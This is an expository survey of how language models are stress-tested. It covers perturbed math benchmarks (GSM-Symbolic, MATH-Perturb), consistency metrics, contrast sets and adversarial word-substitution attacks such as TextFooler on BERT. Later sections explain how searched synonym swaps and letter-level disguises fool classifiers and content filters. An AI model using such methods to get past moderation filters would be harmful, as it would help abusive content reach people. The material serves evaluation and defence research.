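GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 grade-school math word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range of values and added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 test sets of 100 problems each.

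Changing a name in a question is a label-preserving edit because the answer stays the same. Changing a number usually changes the answer but not the steps needed to reach it, so a model that can solve the original should be able to solve the new version.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, 21 of them open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four from OpenAI. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models. Two columns cover problems with one or two extra conditions that affect the answer, such as a further price change during a phone call. The last column covers problems with an added statement that should not affect the answer.

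| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

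In the full results, 22 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than on the new versions. Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They also propose that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

### How much of the drop is sampling error?

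A drop of a few points is hard to interpret when one of the scores comes from only 100 problems. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, treat each answer as a weighted coin toss with the model's accuracy *p* as the probability of success. The standard error of a score on *n* problems is then

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 88% on the original questions. The standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 100), or 3.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%. The model's average on the new versions, 82.1%, is inside this interval.

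Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. When they combined the results of seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline (one-sided p-values of 0.02 and 0.04 for two choices of models).

Two of the four significant results may come from an error in the published scores. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version are both listed at 25.6% on the altered questions, with the same spread, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B are both listed at 74.6%, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. Someone may have entered one model's results twice in each pair.

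Mirzadeh and colleagues used a different test, which compares the average of the 50 new scores with the original score, and found that nearly all the drops they checked were significant. For Phi-3.5-mini, the 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.5 points (3.4 ÷ √50), and the original score is 12 standard errors above it. But this test treats the original score of 88% as exact. Another approach is to test whether the original problems look like one more set drawn from the templates. Their score is 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the 50 sets, and a score that high would occur by chance about once in 25 draws. For a single model, this is suggestive but not conclusive.

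Mirzadeh and colleagues also object to the coin-toss model. They argue that someone who understands a problem should still solve it after the names change, so evaluators should measure how often a model solves renamed versions of problems it originally got right. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed to solve the renamed versions. This is evidence of excessive sensitivity, but not of contamination, which would require the originals to be easier for the model than the new versions.

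Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again. For each model, they fitted a regression that gives every template its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = template difficulty + b·v

Here *v* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, so *b* measures the effect of the change. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the regression 2,000 times on randomly resampled templates. The effect was significant for eight models, whereas by chance alone it would be significant for about one model in 20. It was not significant for Gemma 7B, which fits the suspicion about that model's published score.

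Larger numbers explain part of the effect. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' examples, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template only allows totals between 100 and 500. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions have larger numbers overall, and the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models once they took this into account.

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic errors were an unlikely explanation for the drop. They checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. For a solution with four equations, the chance of getting them all right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%, or about two points. The model's total drop was 7.9 points, so arithmetic errors probably explain only a small part of it.

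The effect also depended on the prompt. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats for the worked examples, and for five of the eight models the effect was not significant in any of the four. For Phi-2, it remained significant when they reworded the examples, but not when the model wrote Python code instead of doing the calculation itself. This suggests that the model had trouble with arithmetic rather than with planning the solution. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer with the reworded examples. The effect may still exist where it was not significant, since 100 templates are too few to reliably detect a small one.

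### Statements that should not affect the answer

The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, the set with irrelevant statements. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on this set, so sampling error can't explain the drop.

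Ambiguity might explain it. People usually mention a detail for a reason, so a reader could take the remark to mean that the small kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the original GSM-NoOp problems are not public, Opus wrote new statements for 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of these statements to be truly irrelevant.

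On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the 2024 study. On the filtered ones, it fell by at most two points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. According to the post, the 2024 findings no longer apply to the best models. But the drop also disappeared for the version of GPT-4o that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published their paper, so the choice of statements seems to matter more than any progress between 2024 and 2026.

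The filter may also have made the test too easy. Language models will probably ignore a statement that another model recognizes as irrelevant, so GPT-5.5 may have removed some fair but tempting distractions. When Opus filtered the statements, it kept about 36% of them instead of 12%, and the drops were still not significant. The two models agreed only weakly on which statements to keep (a kappa of 0.32), and human judgments would be more convincing.

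Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every error from 2024. One problem asks how much Liam should pay now for school supplies and adds the irrelevant detail that "prices were 10% cheaper last year". The model o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

### Small edits that require a new method

If only the numbers in a question change, a model can still get the right answer by following a familiar method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes small edits that make the original method fail. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American competition problems, each in two ways. The simple edit changes the answer but not the method, while the hard edit changes both.

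In one of the original questions, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random to give presentations. The question asks for the probability that the three sit together, which is 1/12 because 10 of the 120 possible groups are consecutive. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. Any of the ten people can go second, and their two neighbors can present in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

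Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, which had to write out their reasoning and could not run code. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of them.

| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

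Every model scored lower on the hard edits than on the originals, by 5 to 32 points. The simple edits are a better baseline than the originals, because both kinds of edit produce new problems with new answers. o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard edits than on the simple ones. Huang and colleagues note that older models' scores had fallen by 58% to 80%, in relative terms, on an earlier version of MATH with new numbers. They see the smaller losses on their simple edits as a sign of progress.

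The drop on hard edits could come from harder problems as well as from blind use of old methods. Huang and colleagues asked for edits that need more difficult mathematics, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also points out that these edits make the problems more complex. To look for blind use, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers to hard versions of problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attribute 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods or conditions. With only 20 cases, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%.

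They also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model with the simple edits. On the hard edits, many wrong answers became correct but many correct ones became wrong, for a net gain of less than five points in most models. This comparison holds difficulty constant, because the model answers the same problem with and without the example. Some of the answers might have changed anyway, though, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the seating problem in half of 20 repeated trials.

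### Changing the rules instead of the question

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, keeps the task but changes its rules. For example, a model has to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 9, 15 + 26 = 42, because 5 and 6 add up to one nine and two ones, so the model should write 2 and carry 1. A model that answers 41 has added in base 10.

A contrast set changes the input from *x* to *x*′ but keeps the rule *g* that determines the right answer, so it compares *g*(*x*) with *g*(*x*′). This tests whether a model responds to a change that matters under the usual rules. Changing the number base instead keeps the input and replaces the rule with *g*′. Comparing *g*(*x*) with *g*′(*x*) tests whether the model's skill depends on the usual rules.

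Models generally did worse under the unfamiliar rules. They may have memorized procedures for base 10, but people also find base 9 harder, and a model might misunderstand the instruction. One can check for this by asking an easy question about the new rule, such as which number follows 8 in base 9 (the answer is 10).

### Memorized problems, misleading cues and harder questions

A drop on altered questions can have several causes at once. Each calls for a different control:

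| Explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorized the originals | Make equally difficult versions of problems that were in the training data and of problems that weren't | Accuracy falls mainly on the problems from the training data |
| The model relies on a spurious cue | Compare edits that make the cue misleading with equally difficult edits that don't | Accuracy falls mainly when the cue misleads, and the wrong answers are the ones the cue suggests |
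| The altered questions are harder | Test people on both versions, or test the model on new questions that are equally hard but don't resemble a known problem | People also do worse, or the model does just as badly on the new questions |

The *MATH-Perturb* results show clear signs that MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, memorized specific training problems. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 7.3% after simple edits. The edits did not make the problems harder in general, since on problems from the test set the model solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the edited versions.

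For o1-mini, hard edits lowered accuracy by about 15 points on problems from the training set and 17 points on problems from the test set. If the model had trained only on the training set, memorization would have caused a bigger drop there. But both sets are public and o1-mini may have seen both, so the comparison can't rule out memorization. New problems of equal difficulty would be a better control and would also help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of using old methods.

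Publishing such controls would let developers train on them, but keeping them private prevents others from checking the labels, as happened with GSM-NoOp.

### When consistent answers are wrong

Nalbandyan and colleagues use label-preserving changes to test whether a model gives the same answer each time. They asked nine open models the same questions with ten different prompts, with the answer choices in different orders, and with five random seeds. The questions came from MATH and two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval. For each question, they compare every pair of answers:

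consistency rate = average over questions of (pairs of answers that agree) ÷ (all pairs)

If a model gives one answer to eight of the ten prompts and a second answer to the other two, 29 of the 45 pairs of answers (28 + 1) agree, or 64%. The formula doesn't include the gold label. Nalbandyan and colleagues argue that if two models are about equally accurate, the one that makes the same mistakes every time is preferable.

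Accuracy also depended on the format. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B led Llama 3.1 70B by one point (70.5% to 69.5%) with one order of the answer choices and by 12 points (75% to 63%) with another. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied across the prompts by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model, excluding a prompt that required a single-letter reply and sharply lowered every model's score. When only the random seed changed, the smallest model, Qwen2 7B, was the most consistent on both multiple-choice benchmarks (92.5% and 95.8%), despite its low accuracy.

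Contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which every answer is correct, can give the opposite ranking. In this invented example, two models answer four questions with three prompts each. The first two questions form one contrast set, and the last two form another.

| | Gold label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 7 greater than 5? | Yes | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, no |
| Is 7 less than 5? | No | Yes, yes, yes | No, no, yes |
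| Is 12 divisible by 4? | Yes | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, no |
| Is 12 divisible by 5? | No | Yes, yes, yes | No, no, yes |
| **Accuracy** | | 50% | 67% |
| **Consistency rate** | | 100% | 33% |
| **Contrast consistency, averaged over prompts** | | 0% | 67% |

Model A always answers yes, which is excessive invariance, so its consistency rate is perfect. Model B answers the questions correctly with two of the prompts but reverses all its answers with the third. The consistency rate reveals Model B's sensitivity to the prompt but not Model A's failure.

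### Metamorphic tests of learning from a prompt

If a prompt's wording can affect the answers, better examples in the prompt might make a model more robust. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, studied this with metamorphic tests, which, like CheckList, check how the answer to an edited input relates to the answer to the original. They edited 50 chat messages for sentiment analysis and 50 yes/no questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the messages and answered the questions with zero, one or a few examples in the prompt.

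Without examples, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the sentiment tests, depending on the kind of edit, and Gemini passed 74% to 90%. Adding examples helped with some kinds of edit but not consistently. On yes/no questions with negation, GPT-4o passed 66% with no examples, 68% with one and 60% with a few, though the drop from 66% to 60% is only three questions. Supplying relevant facts with each question raised its pass rate on negation to between 78% and 84%.

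Some failures are clear errors. GPT-4o answered no when asked whether an anchovy born in 2020 could survive the 25th US census, but yes when the same question began with "Considering an anchovy born in 2020". The negation results are less reliable. Racharak and colleagues expect negation to reverse the answer, but their examples keep the question's meaning, changing "tired" to "not energetic" and, in a question about penguins in Miami, "common" to "not uncommon". If they scored these cases by their definition, a model that understood both versions would fail.

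Replacing a word with a synonym can change the right answer. GPT-4o changed its rating from neutral to negative when "I'm really hungry" became "I'm really starving". The test counts this as a failure, although many readers would also consider the new sentence more negative.

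## What these tests and attack success rates each measure

Contrast sets, CheckList's tests and adversarial attacks all test a model on edited or specially written inputs, but a model that does well on one can do badly on another. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. An attack tries to change the model's prediction without changing the gold label, whereas a contrast set usually changes the gold label and tests whether the prediction changes with it.

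| Method | Does the edit change the gold label? | Does the model help choose the edit? | What the score describes | Who vouches for the label? | What a failure tells a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFT | No edit, only new examples | No | An average over the examples | The tester | The model gets a named behavior wrong |
| INV | No | No | An average over texts, with preset edits | The tester's rule for the edit | The model reacts to something irrelevant |
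| DIR | Sometimes | No | An average over texts, with preset edits | The tester's rule for the edit | The model doesn't respond as it should to a known change |
| Contrast set | Usually | No | The share of sets with every answer right | The experts who wrote the edits | The decision boundary is wrong near the pivot |
| Word-substitution attack | It shouldn't | Yes, at every step | The worst case that the search can find | A similarity program, and sometimes people afterward | A particular wording breaks this particular model |

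Kaushik and colleagues' revised test reviews belong with the contrast sets, except that crowd workers wrote the edits.

### Preset edits and searched edits

An invariance test (INV) and a word-substitution attack use the same kind of edit, one that should not change the gold label. In an INV, the tester chooses the edits in advance, whereas an attack tries many and keeps the most damaging. For example, one CheckList INV adds a made-up web address or user name to tweets, and Amazon's sentiment service failed 24.8% of the cases. *Beyond Accuracy* describes these additions as "random (not adversarial)" and lists worst-case security among the problems that CheckList can't directly address.

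The number of edits makes a large difference. Suppose each permitted edit has an independent chance *q* of changing the model's prediction. The chance that at least one of *k* edits changes it is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If *q*, the chance that one random edit exposes a failure, is 2%, ten edits expose at least one failure 18% of the time, and 200 edits do so 98% of the time. The same model could have an INV failure rate of 2% and, against an attack that tries 200 edits, an attack success rate of 98%. The true gap should be smaller, because real edits aren't independent. A model that handles one synonym correctly will probably handle a similar one too.

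Contrast consistency also measures a limited worst case, since one wrong answer fails the whole set. But each set has only a few examples, and the experts wrote them without checking the model's answers.

Jin and colleagues measured one part of the effect of searching, the choice of which words to change. TextFooler normally starts with the words whose deletion most reduces BERT's confidence. In a second run, they picked words at random instead and changed the same share of each text. The table converts their accuracy figures into attack success rates.

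| Dataset | Words ranked by their effect on BERT | Words picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 87% | 21% |
| AG News | 87% | 14% |
| SNLI | 96% | 34% |

The second run still consulted BERT to choose each replacement word, so edits that were random throughout would presumably have succeeded even less often.

### Two classifiers and 100 reviews

An invented example shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. Two sentiment classifiers correctly label the same 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative. An expert edits each review once to change its correct label, and an attacker then tries to fool each classifier by swapping words for synonyms.

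The first classifier ignores every small edit, so the attacker can never change its answer and the attack success rate is 0%. The classifier also keeps its answer after the expert's edits, so it gets all 100 edited reviews wrong and its contrast consistency is 0%.

The second classifier uses two short lists of words, one positive and one negative. It predicts positive if a review contains more words from the positive list than from the negative list, and negative otherwise. In 75 of the reviews, the expert replaces listed words with words from the opposite list, such as "perfect" with "dreadful", and the classifier predicts the new label correctly. In the other 25, the expert reverses the verdict with a phrase like "supposed to be", which is on neither list, so the classifier's prediction stays the same and is now wrong. Its contrast consistency is 75%.

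The attacker replaces "perfect" with "spotless", which isn't on the list. The classifier predicts negative when it finds no listed words, so replacing all the listed words in a positive review changes the prediction. The attacker manages this for 45 of the 50 positive reviews. Negative reviews are harder because removing their listed words leaves the prediction negative. The attacker succeeds only with the 15 that also contain some listed praise. The attack success rate is therefore 60%.

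| Classifier | Attack success rate (lower is better) | Contrast consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores small edits | 0% | 0% |
| Uses a word list | 60% | 75% |

The first classifier is perfect when judged by attack success rate but useless when judged by contrast consistency, while the second is poor on the first measure and fairly good on the other. Neither understands reviews, but the second at least responds to their content.

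### BERT on IMDb reviews

Both kinds of result exist for BERT on IMDb, and the last row of the table follows from the published figures. On the contrast set, BERT labeled the original correctly in 93.8% of pairs and both versions correctly in 77.8%. It therefore passed 82.9% of the pairs whose original it had labeled correctly and failed the other 17.1%.

| | TextFooler | Expert contrast set |
|---|---|---|
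| Reviews | 1,000 | 488 |
| Gold label after the edit | Should be the same | Reversed |
| BERT's accuracy on the originals | 90.9% | 93.8% |
| BERT's accuracy on the edited reviews | 13.6% | 84.2% |
| Correctly labeled originals that BERT gets wrong after the edit | 85.0% | 17.1% |

The rates in the last row depend on how thoroughly each test searched for failures, so they don't show that BERT is five times as prone to excessive sensitivity as to excessive invariance. TextFooler queried BERT about 1,100 times per review and changed about 13 words in a review of average length. The expert wrote one version without seeing BERT's answers. A search through 1,100 label-changing edits would surely find more failures than that one version did, and replacing one word with a random synonym would find fewer than TextFooler did.

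The attack figure also depends on TextFooler's settings. When Jin and colleagues removed the check on sentence similarity, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 13.6% to 11.2%, and the attack changed 4.0% of the words instead of 6.1%. They had people check the labels for film-review sentences and SNLI pairs, but not for these longer reviews. The two BERT models also came from different research groups, although this probably matters much less than the choice of edits.

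The same difficulty affects benchmarks that combine both kinds of example. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) includes CheckList sentences such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" alongside the output of word-substitution attacks. One such attack changes "far less funny than the original" to "far smaller funny than the original". An average over both would mix a model's mistakes on ordinary sentences about changed opinions with its mistakes on wording that hardly anyone would write.

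### Attacks that break grammar or meaning

An attack success rate measures excessive sensitivity only if the gold label is still correct after the attack. Jin and colleagues give examples of faulty substitutions. One changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is a synonym of "show" in a different sense. Another changed a man who "is biking" to a man who "is motorcycle".

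Morris and colleagues examined two synonym attacks and found that the alterations often changed the text's meaning and that 38% of the altered texts had new grammatical errors. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) summarizes the four constraints they propose for a successful attack: the altered text must keep its meaning, have no new grammatical errors, resemble the original at the character level and not look suspicious in context.

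Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on edits without changing the model, so the whole drop in the success rate, more than 70 percentage points, comes from what counts as a permitted edit. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because automatic filters make mistakes in both directions and a stricter threshold also rejects some good synonyms. With fewer candidates left, the search may miss a valid attack. The looser setting probably overstates the model's weakness, and the stricter one may understate it.

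Invalid labels can also distort the results of attacks that use newer language models to write the edits. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) examines systems that answer questions by following links in Freebase, a large database of facts. It used Llama 3.3 70B to alter the questions and automatic filters to check the changes. One type of attack, which substitutes a different entity in the question, left 45.6% of the questions on one dataset with no valid answer in the database. One system answered 8.2% of all the altered questions correctly, but 14.1% of those that still had an answer. Both scores are very low, so the attack did expose a weakness, but the unanswerable questions made that weakness look worse.

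### Searching for answers that should have changed

Attackers can also search for edits that change the correct label but not the model's prediction. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues did this in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020) with a large BERT model trained on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension dataset that includes over 43,000 questions with no answer in the passage. The model can reply that a question has no answer, which is the correct response when an edit makes the question unanswerable.

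One passage says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT answered correctly with 98% confidence. When the search replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT still answered San Mateo, with 99% confidence.

The search replaces words in the question with others of the same part of speech, or names with other names of the same type. It keeps the most promising versions at each step and edits them again. An attack succeeds only if BERT gives the same answer with higher confidence than it did for the original question. With one replacement and 32 candidates at each step, part-of-speech edits succeeded on more than 60% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer. A larger search raised this to 95%. Name edits succeeded on more than half of these questions.

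Welbl and colleagues then read 100 successful attacks of each kind:

| | Part-of-speech edits | Name edits |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: the right answer has changed | 51% | 84% |
| Same answer as before | 15% | 5% |
| Incoherent, such as "Who built the monks?" | 24% | 5% |
| Grammatical error | 10% | 6% |

If about half of the attacks behind the 95% are valid, BERT has a confirmed failure on roughly 48% of the questions. The true share may be higher, because many questions had several successful attacks, and a question with an invalid attack may also have a valid one. Even 48% is a high rate of excessive invariance for a model trained on thousands of unanswerable questions. But that training did help. With a small search, name edits succeeded on 34% of SQuAD2.0 questions, compared with 70% for a model trained on the older SQuAD1.1, which has no unanswerable questions.

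These results let us compare preset and searched edits for both kinds of error. Every figure is for a version of BERT, but the tasks differ, so only large differences mean much.

| | Preset edits | Searched edits |
|---|---|---|
| The answer should stay the same | 7.6% (new locations in tweets) | 85.0% (TextFooler on IMDb) |
| The answer should change | 17.1% (expert edits of IMDb reviews) | 95% (part-of-speech edits on SQuAD2.0) |

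In both rows, the failure rate is far higher when the edits come from a search. Even after discounting many attacks as invalid, these figures therefore depend more on the method of choosing edits than on which error the edits test for.

### Both errors on one model

The cleanest comparison of excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance would use the same model, texts and kind of edit. CheckList has one such pair of tests for detecting duplicate questions. Changing a name in both questions shouldn't affect the answer, but BERT changed its prediction in 11.8% of cases. Changing the name in only one question should make the two different, but BERT still called them duplicates in 35.1% of cases. Its excessive invariance to names was about three times as common as its excessive sensitivity, and neither test searched for edits that would fool the model.

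Racharak and colleagues' 2025 tests of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also included both kinds of expectation, but their negation tests have doubtful labels and so cannot reliably measure excessive invariance.

On the same question pair, a model can wrongly change its answer after an edit that preserves the meaning and wrongly keep its answer after an edit that changes it. In an example from *Balanced Adversarial Training*, by Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), BERT correctly judged two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems to be duplicates. When "digital" became "digitized" in one of them, BERT changed its answer to "not duplicates". When "difference" became "sameness" instead, it still answered "duplicates", with 97.6% confidence.

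### Why reducing one error can increase the other

Developers often defend a model by training it to give the same answer to every version of an input within some distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this can make the model excessively invariant if the distance doesn't match human judgment.

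Suppose the smallest change that gives an image a different gold label has size 0.3, while some harmless changes have size 0.5. A model that keeps its correct answer for all changes up to 0.2 may still react to the harmless ones. If it keeps that answer for all changes up to 0.4, it must get the image with the different gold label wrong. Protecting against every harmless change would require a limit of at least 0.5, so the model would still make this error.

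Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that solves this problem is as hard as the original task. Under such a measure, an input would always be closer to inputs with the same label than to inputs with a different one, so one could classify it by looking up its nearest labeled neighbor. Gardner and colleagues avoid the problem in their contrast sets by letting experts decide which edits count as small.

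The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images automatically and 50 by hand, then asked 40 people what digits they saw. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the handmade ones.

One of the models came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of this size, assuming that such changes never alter the right answer. On the 100 automatic edits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof, but it did so even on images that had become different digits. Its answers matched what people saw on only 63% of the automatic edits and 12% of the handmade ones.

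When automatic edits of this size changed what people saw, an undefended model agreed with people 51% of the time, and five defended models agreed with them 8% to 27% of the time. Some of these edits exceeded the limits the defenses were designed for, so not all of them count as successful attacks on those defenses. However, in a separate series of models trained with increasing limits, the models with more protection against noise also showed more excessive invariance, even at limits below 0.1.

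Tramèr and colleagues explain how such a model can still do well on ordinary tests. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether an image is an 8, and small changes to the pixels don't affect this number much. But adding bright pixels doesn't turn a digit into an 8, so the cue is spurious. Because it is stable, a defense that rewards stability can lead a model to rely on it. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but models trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

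### How strong the trade-off is for text

Chen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with words. They trained models with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with listed synonyms so that the model learns to ignore such changes. They then measured the success rates of two attacks. The synonym attack works much like TextFooler. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. The table gives results on MultiNLI, in percent. A2T is an ordinary form of adversarial training, and the last row for each model shows the better version of Chen and colleagues' own method.

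| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

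SAFER lowered the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT by 26 points but raised that of antonym attacks by 6. On RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell by 21 points and the antonym rate rose by 11. Across the paper's four datasets, the antonym rate rose by 2 to 11 points. This is a drawback, but on most of these datasets it was much smaller than the improvement against synonym attacks.

The trade-off also depends on the defense and the test. A2T made synonym attacks less successful and hardly affected antonym attacks on MultiNLI. On duplicate questions, it even reduced the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 44.9% to 36.3%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, SAFER increased excessive invariance on duplicate questions but had no significant effect on MultiNLI.

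This trade-off isn't inevitable for text if the permitted edits preserve the gold label. With images, the defended region contained pictures of other digits, but a correct list of synonyms contains no antonyms. SAFER's list may have contained some, though, because Chen and colleagues took the nearest neighbors of each word in GloVe, a set of word vectors based on which words occur together. Opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are often close. If any opposites got onto the list, SAFER directly trained the model to ignore swaps between them. Jin and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to separate synonyms from other related words.

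Balanced training uses both kinds of edit. For an original *x*, a version *x*ₛ with synonyms and a version *x*ₐ with an antonym, it adds this penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ))

*d* is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and *m* is the margin by which the antonym version should be farther away than the synonym version. With a margin of 1, distances of 0.1 to the synonym version and 0.3 to the antonym version give a penalty of 0.8. Training reduces the penalty by moving the synonym version closer and the antonym version farther away.

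Compared with ordinary training, this reduced both attack success rates without reducing BERT's accuracy, but the trade-off remains. Synonym attacks on BERT succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% after SAFER. In a related version of the method, giving more weight to synonyms made antonym attacks more successful, and giving more weight to antonyms made synonym attacks slightly more successful.

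The test itself may also explain part of the gain against antonyms. The training and the attack drew on the same kind of antonym list, and the attack assumes that an antonym always changes the correct label. Chen and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "bad" in a remark about the weather may not change the label if the rest of the sentence already determines it. A model that changed its prediction for every antonym would have an antonym attack success rate of zero but would be wrong in such cases.

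Welbl and colleagues found a case where the two errors decreased together. They trained reading comprehension models to notice changed questions, and their attack then succeeded less often, including on held-out questions and with kinds of edits not used in training. The same models also did better on two older test sets that add a distracting sentence to the passage without changing the answer. A model that matches the whole question to the passage should be better both at noticing changed questions and at ignoring distracting sentences. When a model makes both errors because it overlooks part of the input, training it to use that part can reduce both, but training it only to give stable answers may not.

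### What a search can find

Experts can test only for weaknesses they think of. Gardner and colleagues advise them to start from a list of abilities, so a contrast set will probably miss a weakness that isn't on the list. An attack that searches through synonyms can find errors that would be hard to predict, such as BERT rating a "perfect" performance positive and a "spotless" one negative. TextFooler also showed that it was easy to make fake-news detectors label a real article fake, but much harder to make them label a fake one real.

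Failures found this way are often specific to one model. Jin and colleagues altered IMDb reviews to fool BERT, then gave them to two smaller neural networks, which labeled 84.1% and 85.1% of them correctly, compared with 89% to 90% of the ordinary reviews. Gardner and colleagues' worry that consulting a model ties a test to that model's quirks therefore seems justified for IMDb. On SNLI, more of the failures also occurred in other models, two of which correctly labeled only 58.2% and 54.6% of the pairs altered to fool BERT. Some of these failures may come from wrong gold labels, since people's labels for the altered pairs matched those of the originals only 85% of the time.

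A single wording that fools a model is less useful to a developer than a failed test of negation. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with successful attacks added to its training data, its accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

When people try to get around a system, such as a spam filter or a hate speech detector, its worst case matters even if it is rare, because anyone who finds one working disguise can reuse it and share it. HateCheck includes several disguises, such as swapped letters, missing letters and added spaces, but people who want to evade a detector will try others. Their attacks also don't need to satisfy Morris and colleagues' constraints. A post with bad grammar can still insult its target, so an attack that is invalid as a measure of language understanding may get past a filter.

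The success of such a search depends on the attacker's access to the model. TextFooler relies on confidence scores and many queries, so a service that returns only a label, or limits each user's queries, is harder to attack this way.

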